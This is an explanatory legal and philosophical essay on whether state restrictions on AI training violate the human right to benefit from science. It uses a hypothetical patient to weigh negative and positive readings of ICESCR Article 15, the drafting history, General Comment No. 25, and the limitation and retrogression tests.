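# Does restricting AI violate the right to benefit from science? Negative and positive readings of the right

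## What is the right to benefit from science, and what makes a right negative or positive?

The right to benefit from science, also called the right to science, is a human right under international law. It entitles everyone to share in scientific progress and its results, from vaccines to knowledge. Its main sources are two United Nations documents, Article 27 of the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) and Article 15 of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) (the Covenant). Governments and lawyers neglected the right for decades. An AI restriction is a government rule that bans, delays, caps or conditions the research, training, release or use of AI systems. The right bears on AI because people who are worse off under such a restriction can appeal to the right to oppose it.

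Suppose a state bans the training of more capable AI models for a year because it fears that such models could cause a catastrophe. Companies may still run and sell their existing models. A patient with a disease that no existing medicine can cure argues that the state has violated her right to benefit from science. She says the banned models would have helped researchers find cures, which will now come late, perhaps too late for her.

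Even if her medical prediction is correct, which nobody could be certain of, her conclusion does not follow until she has shown that the right forbids what the state did. Whether it does depends on what the right requires of states.

### The wording of the two texts

Under Article 27(1) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The English verb "share" can mean taking part in something or getting a portion of it. The French, Spanish and Russian versions use verbs that mean "participate", according to *General comment No. 25* (2020), an official interpretation of the right by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The word "benefits" disappeared during the drafting for no apparent reason, and delegates asked for it to be restored because not everyone has the talent to do science. René Cassin,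 the French delegate, agreed that people who could not play an equal part in scientific progress should still share in its benefits.

Unlike the Declaration, the Covenant is a treaty. It entered into force in 1976, and 173 states have ratified it. The United States has signed but not ratified it. We assume the patient's state is one of the 173. Three provisions of the Covenant's Article 15 matter to her.

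- Article 15(1)(b): the states parties recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".
- Article 15(2): the steps that states take to realise the right in full must include whatever is needed to conserve, develop and spread science and culture.
- Article 15(3): the states "undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".

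A government complies with the second of these provisions by acting, for example by paying for laboratories or training scientists, whereas it complies with Article 15(3) mostly by leaving researchers alone. Neither provision is enough to decide the patient's case. She does no research, so the ban does not stop any of hers, although she may argue that the researchers' freedom exists partly for her sake. As for the development of science, Article 2(1) of the Covenant obliges a state to achieve the Covenant's rights over time, as far as its resources allow. It is far from obvious that a one-year halt to one line of research breaches this duty, which lawyers call progressive realisation.

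The patient has to rely on Article 15(1)(b), which protects the right to "enjoy" the benefits of scientific progress but does not settle whether the state must supply those benefits or refrain from taking them away. Other articles of the Covenant are clearer. Article 13 requires primary education to be free to all, so states must provide it. Article 8 protects the right of trade unions to function freely, which mainly requires governments not to interfere.

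### Negative and positive rights

A negative right is a claim that others not do something to you, such as harm you or stop you from acting, while a positive right is a claim that others do something for you, such as supply a good or protect you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the usual examples of a negative right against assault and a positive right to welfare assistance.

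Whether a right is negative or positive depends on the duty it imposes, not on the good it protects. For example, a claim not to be killed and a claim to be rescued both protect a person's life. A duty is negative if the duty-bearer, meaning the person, company or state that owes the duty, could comply by doing nothing at all. It is positive if the duty-bearer would have to act.

The patient's complaint can then take two forms. On the negative reading, the right protects her freedom to obtain the cures that willing developers and researchers would have produced, and the ban interferes with that freedom. On the positive reading, the right gives her a claim to cures that do not yet exist, and the ban, by delaying them, at most fails to provide them.

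Under both the negative and the positive reading, a ban is an action, since the state passed a law and could have satisfied the patient by passing none. The readings differ on whether the law took from her anything she had a claim to keep. The fact that the state acted doesn't settle this, because a state that cancels a grant also acts, and most people would still describe the result as a good no longer provided.

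The classification matters because negative duties are easier to establish than positive ones. *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* (Lichtenberg 2010) observes that no one disputes that people have duties not to harm others, whereas it is controversial whether duties to give aid exist, and those who accept such duties disagree about how far they go. So a patient who can show interference may begin from a kind of duty that her opponents already accept. If she can show only a failure to provide, she must first establish that the state owed her the provision, and then that it owed her this much of it, this soon. The initial strength of her claim matters because it has to be weighed against the claims of people who assert a right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk by others without sufficient justification (the risk right).

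The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry covers two familiar reasons for thinking that positive rights are weaker than negative ones. The first is that resources are scarce. Everyone can respect everyone else's negative rights at the same time by holding back, but positive claims may together exceed the resources that exist. The second reason, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that without institutions, everyone would still clearly have a duty not to assault you, but it would be unclear who must give you health care, or how much. Some philosophers conclude that a positive right of this kind is not a genuine right until institutions assign the duty to somebody.

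O'Neill's point has less force against the patient than against someone who claims a right to medicine in a state of nature, because the Covenant places the duty on the state. It still has some force because the patient's state may never have had the means to build the models or find the cures, and the developers, who did, are not parties to the Covenant.

### Liberties and claims

The word "freedom" in the negative reading needs care. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that lawyers used the single word "right" for several different relations, and two of them are easy to run together here. In a slightly simplified form:

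- A has a *liberty* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege".)
- A has a *claim* that B do something, or not do it, if and only if B owes A a duty to do it, or not to do it.

A liberty concerns only what its holder may do, and implies nothing about what other people may do to her. Hohfeld's example was a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to keep out of his way. The man has a liberty to eat the salad, so he wrongs nobody if he manages to eat it. But because he has no claim against interference, an owner who grips the dish so tightly that he cannot get at the food does not wrong him either.

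The law can add such a claim, and often does. Hohfeld argued that the claim does not follow from the liberty, so adding it is a separate decision that somebody has to defend on grounds of justice or policy. He criticized the English judge Lord Lindley for missing this step in *Quinn v. Leathem*. Lindley began with a man's liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, and went straight to a general duty on everyone else not to prevent such dealings.

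The patient is in danger of the same mistake. Her argument might run as follows.

1. Before the ban, developers were at liberty to train more capable models, and the patient was at liberty to use any cures that came of them.
2. The ban ended the developers' liberty, and so made the patient's liberty useless to her for as long as the cures are missing.
3. Therefore the state violated the patient's right.

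Both premises may be true and the conclusion still false. Legislatures impose new duties all the time, and every new duty ends a liberty that somebody had. A bare liberty offers no protection against this. The patient needs a further premise, that she has a claim against the state that it not remove or frustrate these particular liberties. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a bare liberty cannot be a negative right, because a negative right concerns other people's conduct and a liberty concerns only its holder's. For researchers, Article 15(3) comes close to supplying the missing premise, since states undertake there to respect the freedom that research needs. A patient has to argue for that premise, and the whole case for the negative reading depends on whether her argument succeeds.

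An immunity, another relation in Hohfeld's scheme, could also protect the patient. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the legal ability to change her position. For example, the United States Congress cannot impose on Americans a duty to kneel daily before a cross. If the patient's right were an immunity, the ban would be void. Human rights treaties do not ordinarily void conflicting laws, so she should look for a claim instead. A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law, but its statute stays in force at home unless domestic law provides otherwise.

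### The objection that every right is both

Some writers reject the distinction between negative and positive rights, or at least the way people use it. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that the supposedly negative right to physical security and the supposedly positive right to subsistence each require both restraint and provision. To be secure, people need police and courts as well as a duty on others not to attack them. People who can feed themselves may need only that nobody take away their means of doing so. Article 1(2) of the Covenant imposes a duty of this kind by forbidding anyone to deprive a people of its own means of subsistence.

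Holmes and Sunstein (1999), in *The Cost of Rights*, made the same objection by pointing to public budgets. They argued that all legally enforceable rights cost money, including the rights to property, speech and religion that conservatives think of as mere freedom from government. Without taxes, there would be nobody to codify, protect or enforce them. Protecting citizens from assault may cost a state more than paying them welfare. All rights are therefore positive in the sense that citizens can demand that the state enforce them.

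The objection also works in the other direction. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR) points out that some states block food or medical supplies to groups or regions they disfavour. Health care is the standard example of a positive right, yet these states violate it by interfering. The example is uncomfortably close to the patient's, except that the supplies already exist.

If this is correct, it seems nobody can say whether the right to benefit from science is negative or positive, and the distinction between the two readings disappears. International practice seems to support this. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says the right includes both freedoms and entitlements, and gives states both negative and positive obligations. In her report *Right to participate in science*, Xanthaki (2024), the UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, repeats an earlier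 list of the right's contents that includes both access to the benefits of science and the freedom to do research.

But the objection shows only that whole rights cannot be sorted into negative and positive ones. It does not show that duties cannot be. *Counting the cost of feeling free*, a review of Holmes and Sunstein's book in Times Higher Education, makes this point with the example of torture. A citizen will mostly worry about whether the state trains its police properly and stops those who are tempted to torture, and these are positive matters. Her immunity from torture by state agents is still a right that they refrain from doing something. The duty to train the police is separate from the duty not to torture, and the cost of training does not turn the duty not to torture into a duty to provide something.

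Human rights lawyers have long applied the distinction between negative and positive to duties instead of whole rights. CESR describes a scheme in which every human right gives a state three duties: to respect the right by not interfering with it, to protect it by stopping others from interfering, and to fulfil it by providing what people need to enjoy it. Only the duty to respect is negative. The two readings of the patient's complaint therefore disagree about which duty the ban could have breached. She cannot win just by showing that the right to benefit from science includes some negative duties, which everyone accepts, and the state cannot win just by showing that it includes some positive ones.

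Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, distinguishes two views of how to count the rights involved. On the common view, which Shue shares, the right not to be tortured is a single right that carries several duties: not to torture, to aid victims, and to investigate and prosecute. On the view Phillips defends, each of these duties corresponds to a separate right. The argument for this view is that a person can release a duty-bearer from one of the duties but not the rest. On the common view, she has then either waived the right or kept it, and neither describes what happened. This may well be a good argument, but it makes no difference to the patient, because the duties are the same on both views and her complaint has to fall under one of them. It is simpler to keep speaking of one right with many duties.

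Classifying duties as negative or positive does not establish which matter more. In a course at Pomona College, a class was reading Shue against Maurice Cranston, a philosopher who held that only civil and political rights were genuine. The teacher suggested that Cranston's side could accept everything Shue had shown and still defend a weaker thesis, that breaches of negative duties are worse than breaches of positive ones. This is not true in every case. A feeble man who tries to thrash someone breaches a negative duty but does little harm, while an adult who leaves a child to drown in a bathtub breaches a positive duty and does great harm. One student held that the thesis may well be true as a generalisation, and the teacher agreed. Shue's argument does not refute that generalisation, because showing that two duties belong to the same basic right does not establish which takes priority.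 So even if the patient shows that her complaint falls under the duty to respect, she will still have to show how much weight it should carry.

### Existing work on AI

Writers on AI and human rights have mostly asked what rights require of AI systems and the people who build them. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) survey academic articles, lists of ethical principles and policy documents in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. Most of the academic work they find treats harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, as human rights problems. Going by their descriptions, none of the three bodies of writing is about whether restricting AI could itself violate a right.

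Bajgar and Horenovsky use the distinction between negative and positive rights for another purpose. They propose that future autonomous systems predict which of their possible actions would violate negative rights, such as the right to life or the protection of property, and discard those plans before acting. They leave out positive rights because they regard the state as the natural duty-bearer for them. Their proposal requires restraint from the AI system, whereas the patient wants the state to refrain from regulating AI.

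Judging her complaint therefore means relying mostly on other sources. Human rights law determines which duties the Covenant imposes and when a state may limit the right. Philosophers who write on doing and allowing harm have long debated whether someone who stops help from reaching a person has harmed that person. The state justifies the ban by citing a danger, and the ethics of risk addresses when some people may expose others to a chance of disaster.

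## What does human rights law require when a government restricts science?

The Covenant allows a government to restrict science if it can justify the restriction. How much justification it needs depends on how lawyers classify the restriction. If the ban on training more capable models limits the patient's right, the state must satisfy the conditions in Article 4. If the ban takes away something people already enjoyed, it is a retrogressive measure, and the state must overcome a strong presumption against it. If the ban only slows progress, the state needs much less justification. The choice between the negative and positive readings largely determines which test applies, because the negative reading leads naturally to Article 4 and the positive reading to the question of slow progress.

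The wording of Article 15 does not settle the classification. Lawyers therefore also look at how delegates came to adopt it and how the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Committee) has interpreted it since.

### The drafting history

In 1948 the Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, proposed that the Universal Declaration state that science should serve progress, democracy, peace and international cooperation. *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* (Kinzelbach, 2024) reconstructs the debate. Several delegations sympathised with these goals but feared that governments would use them as a pretext for controlling scientists. The Saudi delegate pointed out that it could take generations to find out whether an action had contributed to progress. Eleanor Roosevelt, speaking for the United States, rejected the "enslavement of science" for political ends. The proposal lost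 by 25 votes to 10, with seven abstentions.

The same UN committee then accepted, with no votes against, a proposal by the Peruvian delegate José Encinas to add the word "freely" to Article 27. Everyone now has the right "freely to participate in the cultural life of the community" and, later in the same sentence, to share in scientific advancement. Encinas meant "freely" to apply to science too, but the grammar of the English sentence leaves unclear whether it does.

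Czechoslovakia revived the Soviet idea in 1957, during the negotiations on the Covenant, and most states rejected it again. The Chinese delegate objected that if the treaty assigned science a purpose, states would have to interfere with their scientists or risk being accused of breaking the treaty.

These votes are good evidence that states owe researchers a negative duty, but weaker evidence against a ban like the patient's. The delegates refused to let governments tell scientists what to work for, and a state can forbid a dangerous procedure without doing that. The Covenant's negotiators also left room for restrictions. Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, wanted to delete "indispensable" from the phrase "freedom indispensable for scientific research", and the Philippines warned that the word would let states decide how much freedom scientists needed. The British delegate insisted on keeping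 the word so that states could restrict science for reasons of national security, public order and morality, and it stayed in the text.

Other parts of the record favour the positive reading. Delegates restored the word "benefits" in 1948 for the sake of people who would never do science. In 1957 India's delegate insisted that discoveries should benefit all nations, whatever their level of development, and Pakistan's called for much greater efforts to help countries where science had made little progress. They were asking for a share of what science produces, rather than for freedom from government interference.

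The change from "share in" in the Declaration to "enjoy the benefits" in the Covenant is harder to interpret. In *The 'Human Right to Science' qua right to participate in science*, Besson (2023) argues that this was a loss, because the 1948 right covered both taking part in science and enjoying its results, while the 1966 right covers only the results. She blames the Cold War, in which Western governments defended individual freedom and the market, Eastern ones defended the state, and neither side had much interest in science as a shared public activity. In her account, the result was a "purely redistributive right", and the freedom of scientists was moved to a separate provision.

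Kinzelbach describes the 1966 article as "significantly more expanded" than its predecessor. It obliges states to conserve, develop and spread science, and in her view the right remains one of participation. She and Besson disagree less than they seem to, because Besson is writing mainly about Article 15(1)(b) and Kinzelbach about Article 15 as a whole. States may well have narrowed clause (b) while lengthening the article around it. The patient relies on the narrowed clause, which on Besson's reading gives her a claim to a portion of whatever science yields. That claim does not obviously protect anyone's freedom to produce more science.

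Besson regrets the narrowing and argues for restoring participation. The Committee has already done so by interpreting Article 15(1)(b) to include a right to participate in scientific progress. That right gives the patient a say over the ban but no veto, because it includes taking part in decisions about the direction of science, and the ban could result from such a decision.

None of this history is decisive, because drafting records are only a supplementary aid to interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The delegates of 1957 also never discussed how to tell the beneficial effects of science from the harmful ones.

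### General Comment No. 25

The Committee's General Comment No. 25 is the most detailed official account of the right, but its legal weight is limited. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann (2021), in *The Right to Science in Practice*, treat general comments as authoritative interpretations of the Covenant, while Besson stresses that they do not bind states and that there is very little state practice on this right to support them. A government may therefore reject one of the Committee's conclusions, but it would be wise to offer a better reading of the treaty.

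Paragraph 15 divides the right into freedoms and entitlements. The freedoms include taking part in scientific progress and the freedom that research needs, while the entitlements include enjoying the benefits of science without discrimination. The patient wants benefits, so under this division her complaint concerns an entitlement, which suggests the positive reading. But the Committee attaches both negative and positive obligations to freedoms and entitlements alike, so a state could still violate her entitlement by interfering with it.

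Paragraphs 42 to 47 illustrate the duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

- The duty to respect forbids states to interfere "directly or indirectly". They must, for example, end censorship and arbitrary limits on internet access, and must not obstruct collaboration between scientists in different countries unless Article 4 justifies it.
- Under the duty to protect, states must prevent laboratories from discriminating, for instance, and protect people from research that breaks ethical standards.
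- The duty to fulfil calls for measures such as grants, education and internet access.

The patient will rely on the word "indirectly", because the ban applies to developers and affects her only by limiting what they and medical researchers can do. The state will reply that the Committee discusses access to the applications of science mainly under the duty to fulfil, which it calls "particularly important" for creating and guaranteeing that access. Neither passage is conclusive. The Committee's examples of failures to respect the right mostly concern existing knowledge, education and contacts, and it never says whether a state interferes with a benefit by preventing somebody from inventing it.

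### Three tests for the training ban

The three possible classifications put different burdens on the two sides.

| Classification | What the patient must show | What the state must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation (Article 4) | The ban interferes with something her right protects | The ban has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, serves only the general welfare and is proportionate |
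| Retrogressive measure | The ban lowers a level of enjoyment that people had already reached | The ban is necessary, proportionate and no longer than it needs to be, and it spares the core of the right and disadvantaged groups |
| Slow progressive realisation (Article 2(1)) | The state is not taking adequate steps with the resources it has | Little, unless it has failed to meet a core obligation |

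### The ban as a limitation

The patient's best authority for calling the ban a limitation is a passage about drugs. International conventions restrict research on certain substances, including cannabis, on the ground that they are harmful and have no medical value. The Committee notes credible evidence that cannabis helps with some forms of epilepsy. It concludes that prohibiting research on such substances is in principle a limitation of the right to science and must satisfy Article 4, and that states should also weigh the restrictions against their duties under the right to health. This is close to the negative reading, because the Committee asks the state to justify stopping research when patients may miss out on treatments, rather than treating the matter as one of slow provision.

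The analogy is imperfect because cannabis and evidence that it works already exist, whereas the patient's cures depend on models that nobody has trained and discoveries that nobody has made. The cancer patients in *Hristozov v. Bulgaria*, a European human rights case, also wanted a drug that already existed. The Committee does not specify whether the prohibition limits the rights of researchers, patients or both. It adopts a definition of science from UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, under which scientists validate their work by sharing findings and data and through peer review. A company's training run may not count as scientific research under this definition, since a company that trains a model in secret does neither. However, the Committee accepts that businesses carry out a significant proportion of the world's research.

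If she gets past these difficulties, the burden moves to the state, which must meet every condition in Article 4. It cannot avoid these conditions by declaring an emergency and suspending the right, because the Covenant, unlike the parallel treaty on civil and political rights, has no clause that permits this.

1. *The law must determine the limitation.* Porsdam and Porsdam Mann fill in this condition from the Limburg Principles, a set of guidelines on applying the Covenant. The state must act under a law of general application that is already in force, that people can find and understand, and that is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. There must also be remedies against abuse. A statute that defines "more capable" by a measurable threshold should pass. One that lets a minister decide case by case which companies may train could fail.

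2. *The limitation must be compatible with the nature of the right.* The Committee takes this to mean that states must respect the right's minimum core obligations. One of these is to ensure access to applications of science that are critical to the right to health. The ban leaves existing medicines and existing models on the market, so the patient would have to argue that the core includes applications still to be invented. That would be a very large core. It would turn a minimum into a guarantee of medical progress.

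3. *The sole purpose must be to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.* The drafters deliberately left out national security, public order and morals, which other human rights treaties list as legitimate aims. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann infer that this leaves essentially the social and economic wellbeing of each individual, though they concede that security might count as part of it. A state that wants to prevent mass deaths can meet even the narrow version. A state that also wants to shield a national company from competitors has a problem with the word "solely". The reference to a democratic society matters to the patient because, on their account, it forbids a government to leave anyone's welfare out of the calculation, including hers.

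4. *The limitation must be proportionate.* The Committee derives two requirements from this. Where several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that least restricts economic, social and cultural rights. And the burdens on the enjoyment of the right should not outweigh the benefits of the limitation.

The ban is hardest to defend on proportionality. The patient can propose narrower rules, such as licences for training, safety tests before release, or an exemption for models built for medical research. If the danger arises only when the public can use a model, a rule about release would deal with it, and a ban on training would go too far. The state needs evidence that training itself is dangerous, perhaps because thieves could steal the finished model or developers could not control it during tests. It also has to explain why a ban in one country would help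 if developers elsewhere carry on. The Committee warns that fragmented national responses to new technologies, including AI, leave gaps in governance.

The last step of the test proposed by Porsdam and Porsdam Mann requires a government to choose whichever of the remaining options adds most to the general welfare. This step is their own proposal, and it goes beyond the Committee's requirement that the burdens not outweigh the benefits. Under their test, a ban that did more good than harm could still fail if a licensing scheme would do slightly better.

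The strength of the evidence the state needs depends on what kind of limit the training ban is. The Committee accepts limits on applications to keep products safe, and limits on the research process to protect human subjects. It imposes "a strict burden of justification" on limits to the *content* of research. The ban restricts a method and leaves every topic open, so the state will say that the strict burden does not apply. Researchers can reply that the Committee counts the choice of methods as part of their freedom, and that what a more capable model can do is itself a scientific question, which they may be unable to answer without training one.

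The state may then argue that the precautionary principle entitles it to act before anyone can prove the danger. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against unacceptable harm. In paragraph 56 the Committee counts harm as unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. The catastrophe the state fears would qualify on both grounds. But in paragraph 57 the Committee calls the principle controversial for research itself, which states may limit only under Article 4, and notes that the principle applies more broadly to the uses of research. Precaution therefore gives more support to a rule against releasing a model than to a rule against training one. In controversial cases, the Committee wants the risks made public so that society can decide through open deliberation whether to accept them.

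A carefully drafted ban could pass the Article 4 test. It helps that the ban is short and leaves existing models in place. But the state would have to produce specific evidence, and it would lose if it could say only that the technology is new and people are worried.

### The ban as a retrogressive measure

In paragraph 24, the Committee sets out a "strong presumption" that retrogressive measures are not permissible. This presumption would help the patient because the state would have to rebut it. To rely on it, she has to identify something that people had before the ban and no longer have.

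The patient would find it hard to show that the ban is a retrogressive measure, which Porsdam and Porsdam Mann define as an act that reduces the enjoyment of a right relative to its previous level. On the day after the ban, she can obtain every treatment she could obtain the day before. Her expectations have fallen, because she had reason to think that research would soon speed up, but she never had the cures she hoped for. Similarly, a government that stopped a private company from building a new hospital would not lower the level of care people have, as it would by closing an existing one.

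Researchers are in a better position to claim retrogression, because they could train such models last year and now cannot. The Committee's examples of retrogression also concern the conditions for doing science more than the results. They include removing programmes or policies necessary for the development of science, and changing the law in ways that reduce international collaboration. The patient could argue that the legal freedom to train models was one of those necessary policies. Calling the absence of a prohibition a policy would be a stretch but not absurd, particularly if the state had earlier promised developers that it would not regulate them.

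If she succeeds, the state must show that the ban is necessary and proportionate, will last only as long as it is needed, and does not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. Some of the Committee's other criteria fit the case badly. In an earlier statement, which Porsdam and Porsdam Mann reproduce, the Committee listed what it would consider when judging retrogressive measures, including the country's level of development, whether it is in recession, what other serious claims there are on its limited resources, and whether it looked for low-cost options. These criteria suit a government that has cut a vaccination programme because it ran out of money, but the patient's government acted out of fear of an accident and may have plenty of money.

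The order of the questions also matters, because in the test that Porsdam and Porsdam Mann propose, a policy classified as retrogressive will usually fail at the second step, before anyone asks whether it is a legitimate limitation. A state whose best argument is the size of the danger would therefore much rather have its policy treated as a limitation.

### The ban as slow progress

Article 2(1) requires a state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources". The Committee requires these steps to be deliberate, concrete and targeted, and to begin at once or within a reasonably short time. If the ban is merely a delay, the patient must rely on this provision, under which her case is hardest to prove.

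The duty concerns the state's effort as a whole. A government that bans one kind of model for a year while it pays for hospitals, clinical trials and medical research is still taking steps. To prove a breach, the patient would have to show that the whole programme falls short of what the state could afford. The burden of proof shifts to the state only if she identifies an unmet core obligation. The state must then show that it made every reasonable effort to comply.

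Her one good argument here is that scarcity doesn't justify this ban. States usually plead scarcity to defend slow progress, but letting developers train their models would cost the treasury almost nothing, and enforcing the ban probably costs more than lifting it. If maximum available resources include what private companies are willing to spend, the state has turned resources away. But Article 2(1) also refers to "appropriate means", and a government that believes a method could cause a catastrophe may reasonably deny that it is an appropriate means of improving anyone's health.

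### Why the tests are hard to keep apart

The official distinction between a limitation and a retrogressive measure depends on the state's reasons. A limitation restricts a right for the sake of another right or a public interest. A retrogressive measure reduces people's existing enjoyment of a right, typically because the state lacks resources or faces a crisis. In practice the two overlap, because a deliberate new restriction on something people could previously do fits both descriptions, and the Committee demands necessity and proportionality for both. In General Comment No. 25, for example, the Committee treats obstacles to international scientific collaboration as interferences that a state must justify under Article 4 (para. 42), and it lists legal changes that reduce such collaboration as retrogressive measures (para. 24).

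Amrei Müller, a human rights lawyer, has proposed a single standard for all such restrictions, including retrogressive measures. The main argument for it is that governments can currently avoid Article 4's conditions for a legitimate restriction. Article 2(1) contains no such conditions, so a government whose restriction would fail under Article 4 can describe it as a consequence of scarce resources. Philip Alston and Gerard Quinn had earlier complained, similarly, that states can justify limitations in practice under Article 2(1) without defending them in law under Article 4.

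The proposal seems right for cases like the training ban. How good a government's reasons have to be should not depend on whether it went backwards or restricted a right in the public interest. But merging the two tests would not be enough to save the patient's claim. She would still have to show that the ban reduced something she had a claim to, rather than delayed something new. The negative and positive readings disagree about this distinction between a reduction and a delay, and merging the tests would leave it unchanged.

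### Duties to prevent harm from science

So far, the danger has been only the state's reason for limiting the patient's right. In *Look before you leap*, Donders and Plozza (2023) argue that the right itself includes protection from such dangers. Because Article 15(1)(b) protects the *benefits* of science, they infer that people also have a right to protection from its harmful effects, and that states have a corresponding duty to prevent or mitigate harm. If a state knows, or ought to know, that some scientific activity may endanger public health, national security or the rights of others, it should act, and sometimes it may be obliged to restrict science. On this view, the state could defend the ban as a way of carrying out the right to science.

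The word "benefits" is weak support for a duty to prevent harmful science. A right to a share of a company's profits does not include a right to protection from its losses. The word may show only that nobody has a claim to harmful science, which helps a state that restricts such science but does not oblige it to do so. Donders and Plozza have better support elsewhere. In an earlier general comment, the Committee held that states should prevent uses of scientific progress that are contrary to human rights, and in General Comment No. 25 it tells them to prevent or mitigate the health risks of research. According to a University of Cambridge summary of her work, Rumiana Yotova argues that states have a duty to regulate in advance, at home and internationally, so that future research does not damage human dignity and human rights. Even if these arguments fail, states have a separate duty to protect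 life.

Donders and Plozza describe a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, not to guarantee that none occurs. States must exercise due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected in the circumstances. They must consider how foreseeable the risk is, which interests it threatens, and which rights a restriction would burden. Where the evidence is incomplete, the precautionary principle helps to determine when the duty begins. Donders and Plozza cite asbestos as a case where the effects on health called for much earlier intervention. Under Article 4, whatever a state does to prevent harm must still be necessary and proportionate and must leave the core of the right intact.

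Donders and Plozza would divide the burden of proof. The state would have to justify restricting scientific freedom, but those who want to proceed when the risks are unknown would have to show that the possible harms stay within acceptable bounds. This is in some tension with the strict burden the Committee places on states that limit the content of research. If nobody knows whether the next model is dangerous, the strict burden favours the developers, while the divided burden may favour the state. Dividing the burden is easier to defend for facts that only developers have, such as the results of their own safety tests, than for the general question of whether catastrophe is likely.

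Besson develops this idea in a second article, *Anticipation under the human right to science* (2023). She writes that most lawyers treat the prevention of harm as an external limit, in which the right to life or health overrides the right to science. She calls the right to science "dualist" because it protects both an interest in promoting the good effects of science and an interest in avoiding the bad ones, so a conflict between these interests falls within a single right. If Besson is correct, the patient cannot present the case as her right to science against other people's safety, because those people can invoke the same right against the developers.

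She also rejects the Committee's recommended method for resolving such conflicts. She argues that weighing total harms against total benefits treats rights as quantities to maximise, when human rights are meant to protect people from the majority. In her view, a test that depends on scientific certainty is also circular, because it lets scientists judge the dangers of their own work and encourages more of the risky research to find out how risky it is. The training ban illustrates this concern, since the best evidence about whether a more capable model is dangerous might come from training one.

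Besson emphasises legal reasoning and equal public participation rather than calculation. She mentions citizen juries on genome editing in Britain and Australia, and Swiss popular votes on research bans and moratoria. These are sensible ways to decide, but they do not establish how much danger would justify a year's delay. On that point, existing law is less favourable to the ban than her theory might suggest because, as she notes, courts and treaty bodies usually confine the duty of diligence in human rights law to risks of "real" and "immediate" harm. The risk of catastrophe from a model nobody has built yet could be real, but a government would struggle to show that it was immediate.

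## What is the case for saying that AI restrictions interfere with a liberty?

A state has to justify a ban under Article 4 only if the ban interferes with something that a right protects. Whether it does depends on who is complaining. AI restrictions can affect a researcher pursuing a question, a company that wants to build a product, a user who relies on a model already on sale, and a patient who hopes for a future cure. Each loses something different, and some hardly need to invoke the right to benefit from science.

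### Researcher, company, user and patient

The researcher has the most straightforward complaint. She wants to know what a more capable model could do, and the ban forbids the experiment she would need to find out. Article 15(3) protects the freedom of research directly, so she does not have to show that her work would benefit anybody. If the state also forbade her to publish, she could add a complaint about freedom of expression. Boggio and Romano, in *Freedom of research and the right to science*, recommend bringing such cases before regional human rights bodies to challenge laws that prohibit or unreasonably restrict research, such as bans on work with embryos.

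The ban stops the company from training a model and later selling it. Its employees may share the researcher's complaint, but the company's own complaint is mostly about property and trade, which fit poorly under the right to benefit from science. The Universal Declaration protects property in a separate article, and the Covenant omits it.

The training ban does not affect the user, because existing models stay on sale. She could complain about a different restriction, such as an order to withdraw a model that her doctor uses to read scans. Her complaint would then rest mainly on the right to benefit from science, because the state would have taken away something useful that science had produced and a company was offering.

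A patient waiting for a medicine that an AI ban delays can't rely on rights to property or expression, because she does no research and nobody has yet offered her a cure. The right to health would raise the same difficulty as the right to benefit from science, because the medicine hasn't been invented. She therefore depends most on the right to benefit from science, but she also has the most trouble showing that the ban interferes with it.

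A government can weaken the patient's complaint further by exempting medical work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict only research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines checks on compliance. Drug discovery and medical diagnosis would remain free, provided the work does not push general abilities towards superintelligence. The patient would then have to show that her cure depends on the forbidden research and could not come from the permitted research. But the researcher might be worse off than under the training ban, because the draft also restricts work on certain training methods.

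### Why research should be free, and how free

Article 15(3) protects the freedom of research without giving a reason, but the reason determines how much freedom researchers should have. In *Scientific freedom*, the philosopher Wilholt (2010) reconstructs an epistemological argument and a political argument for this freedom. In a later German article, Wilholt (2012) also considers an argument from autonomy.

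According to the argument from autonomy, people need knowledge to reflect on their aims and pursue them effectively, so nobody can be free without the freedom to seek it. Johann Gottlieb Fichte inferred a human right to investigate every possible object of thought, without limit. Wilholt thinks this argument has little force today. At most, it shows that nobody should stop an individual from using her own powers to seek knowledge that matters to her freedom, whereas most scientists work in a large, publicly funded enterprise. He compares science to public roads, which add to everyone's freedom of movement without anyone demanding a freedom to build them. AI companies pay for their own experiments, so the point about public funding does not apply to them, but a firm with a data centre is still very different from an individual using her own powers to seek knowledge.

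The epistemological argument starts from human fallibility. Nobody knows in advance which approaches will succeed, so a community that wants knowledge should let researchers try many of them, including unorthodox ones. In a speech at the University of Halle, the jurist Nicolas Gundling compared the search for wisdom to climbing a peak among a thousand crags. He said that even the most thorough climbers sometimes slip, and that nobody will reach the top if everyone tramples on those who do.

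Wilholt argues that this supports freedom for individual researchers and groups, but not the independence of science as a whole from outside interference. He finds the argument more convincing for the freedom to choose methods than for the freedom to choose topics, since industrial laboratories have done innovative work on topics that somebody else chose. Because the freedom is only a means to knowledge, it can never be worth more to a community than the knowledge it yields.

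The point about methods helps the researcher. The training ban forbids a method, and she can say that officials are in no position to know which methods will be fruitful. The state can reply that it is banning this one because it fears the method will work. Gundling's climbers also risk mainly their own lives. Tolerating mistakes is good policy when other researchers can correct them afterwards, but a much worse one when a single mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

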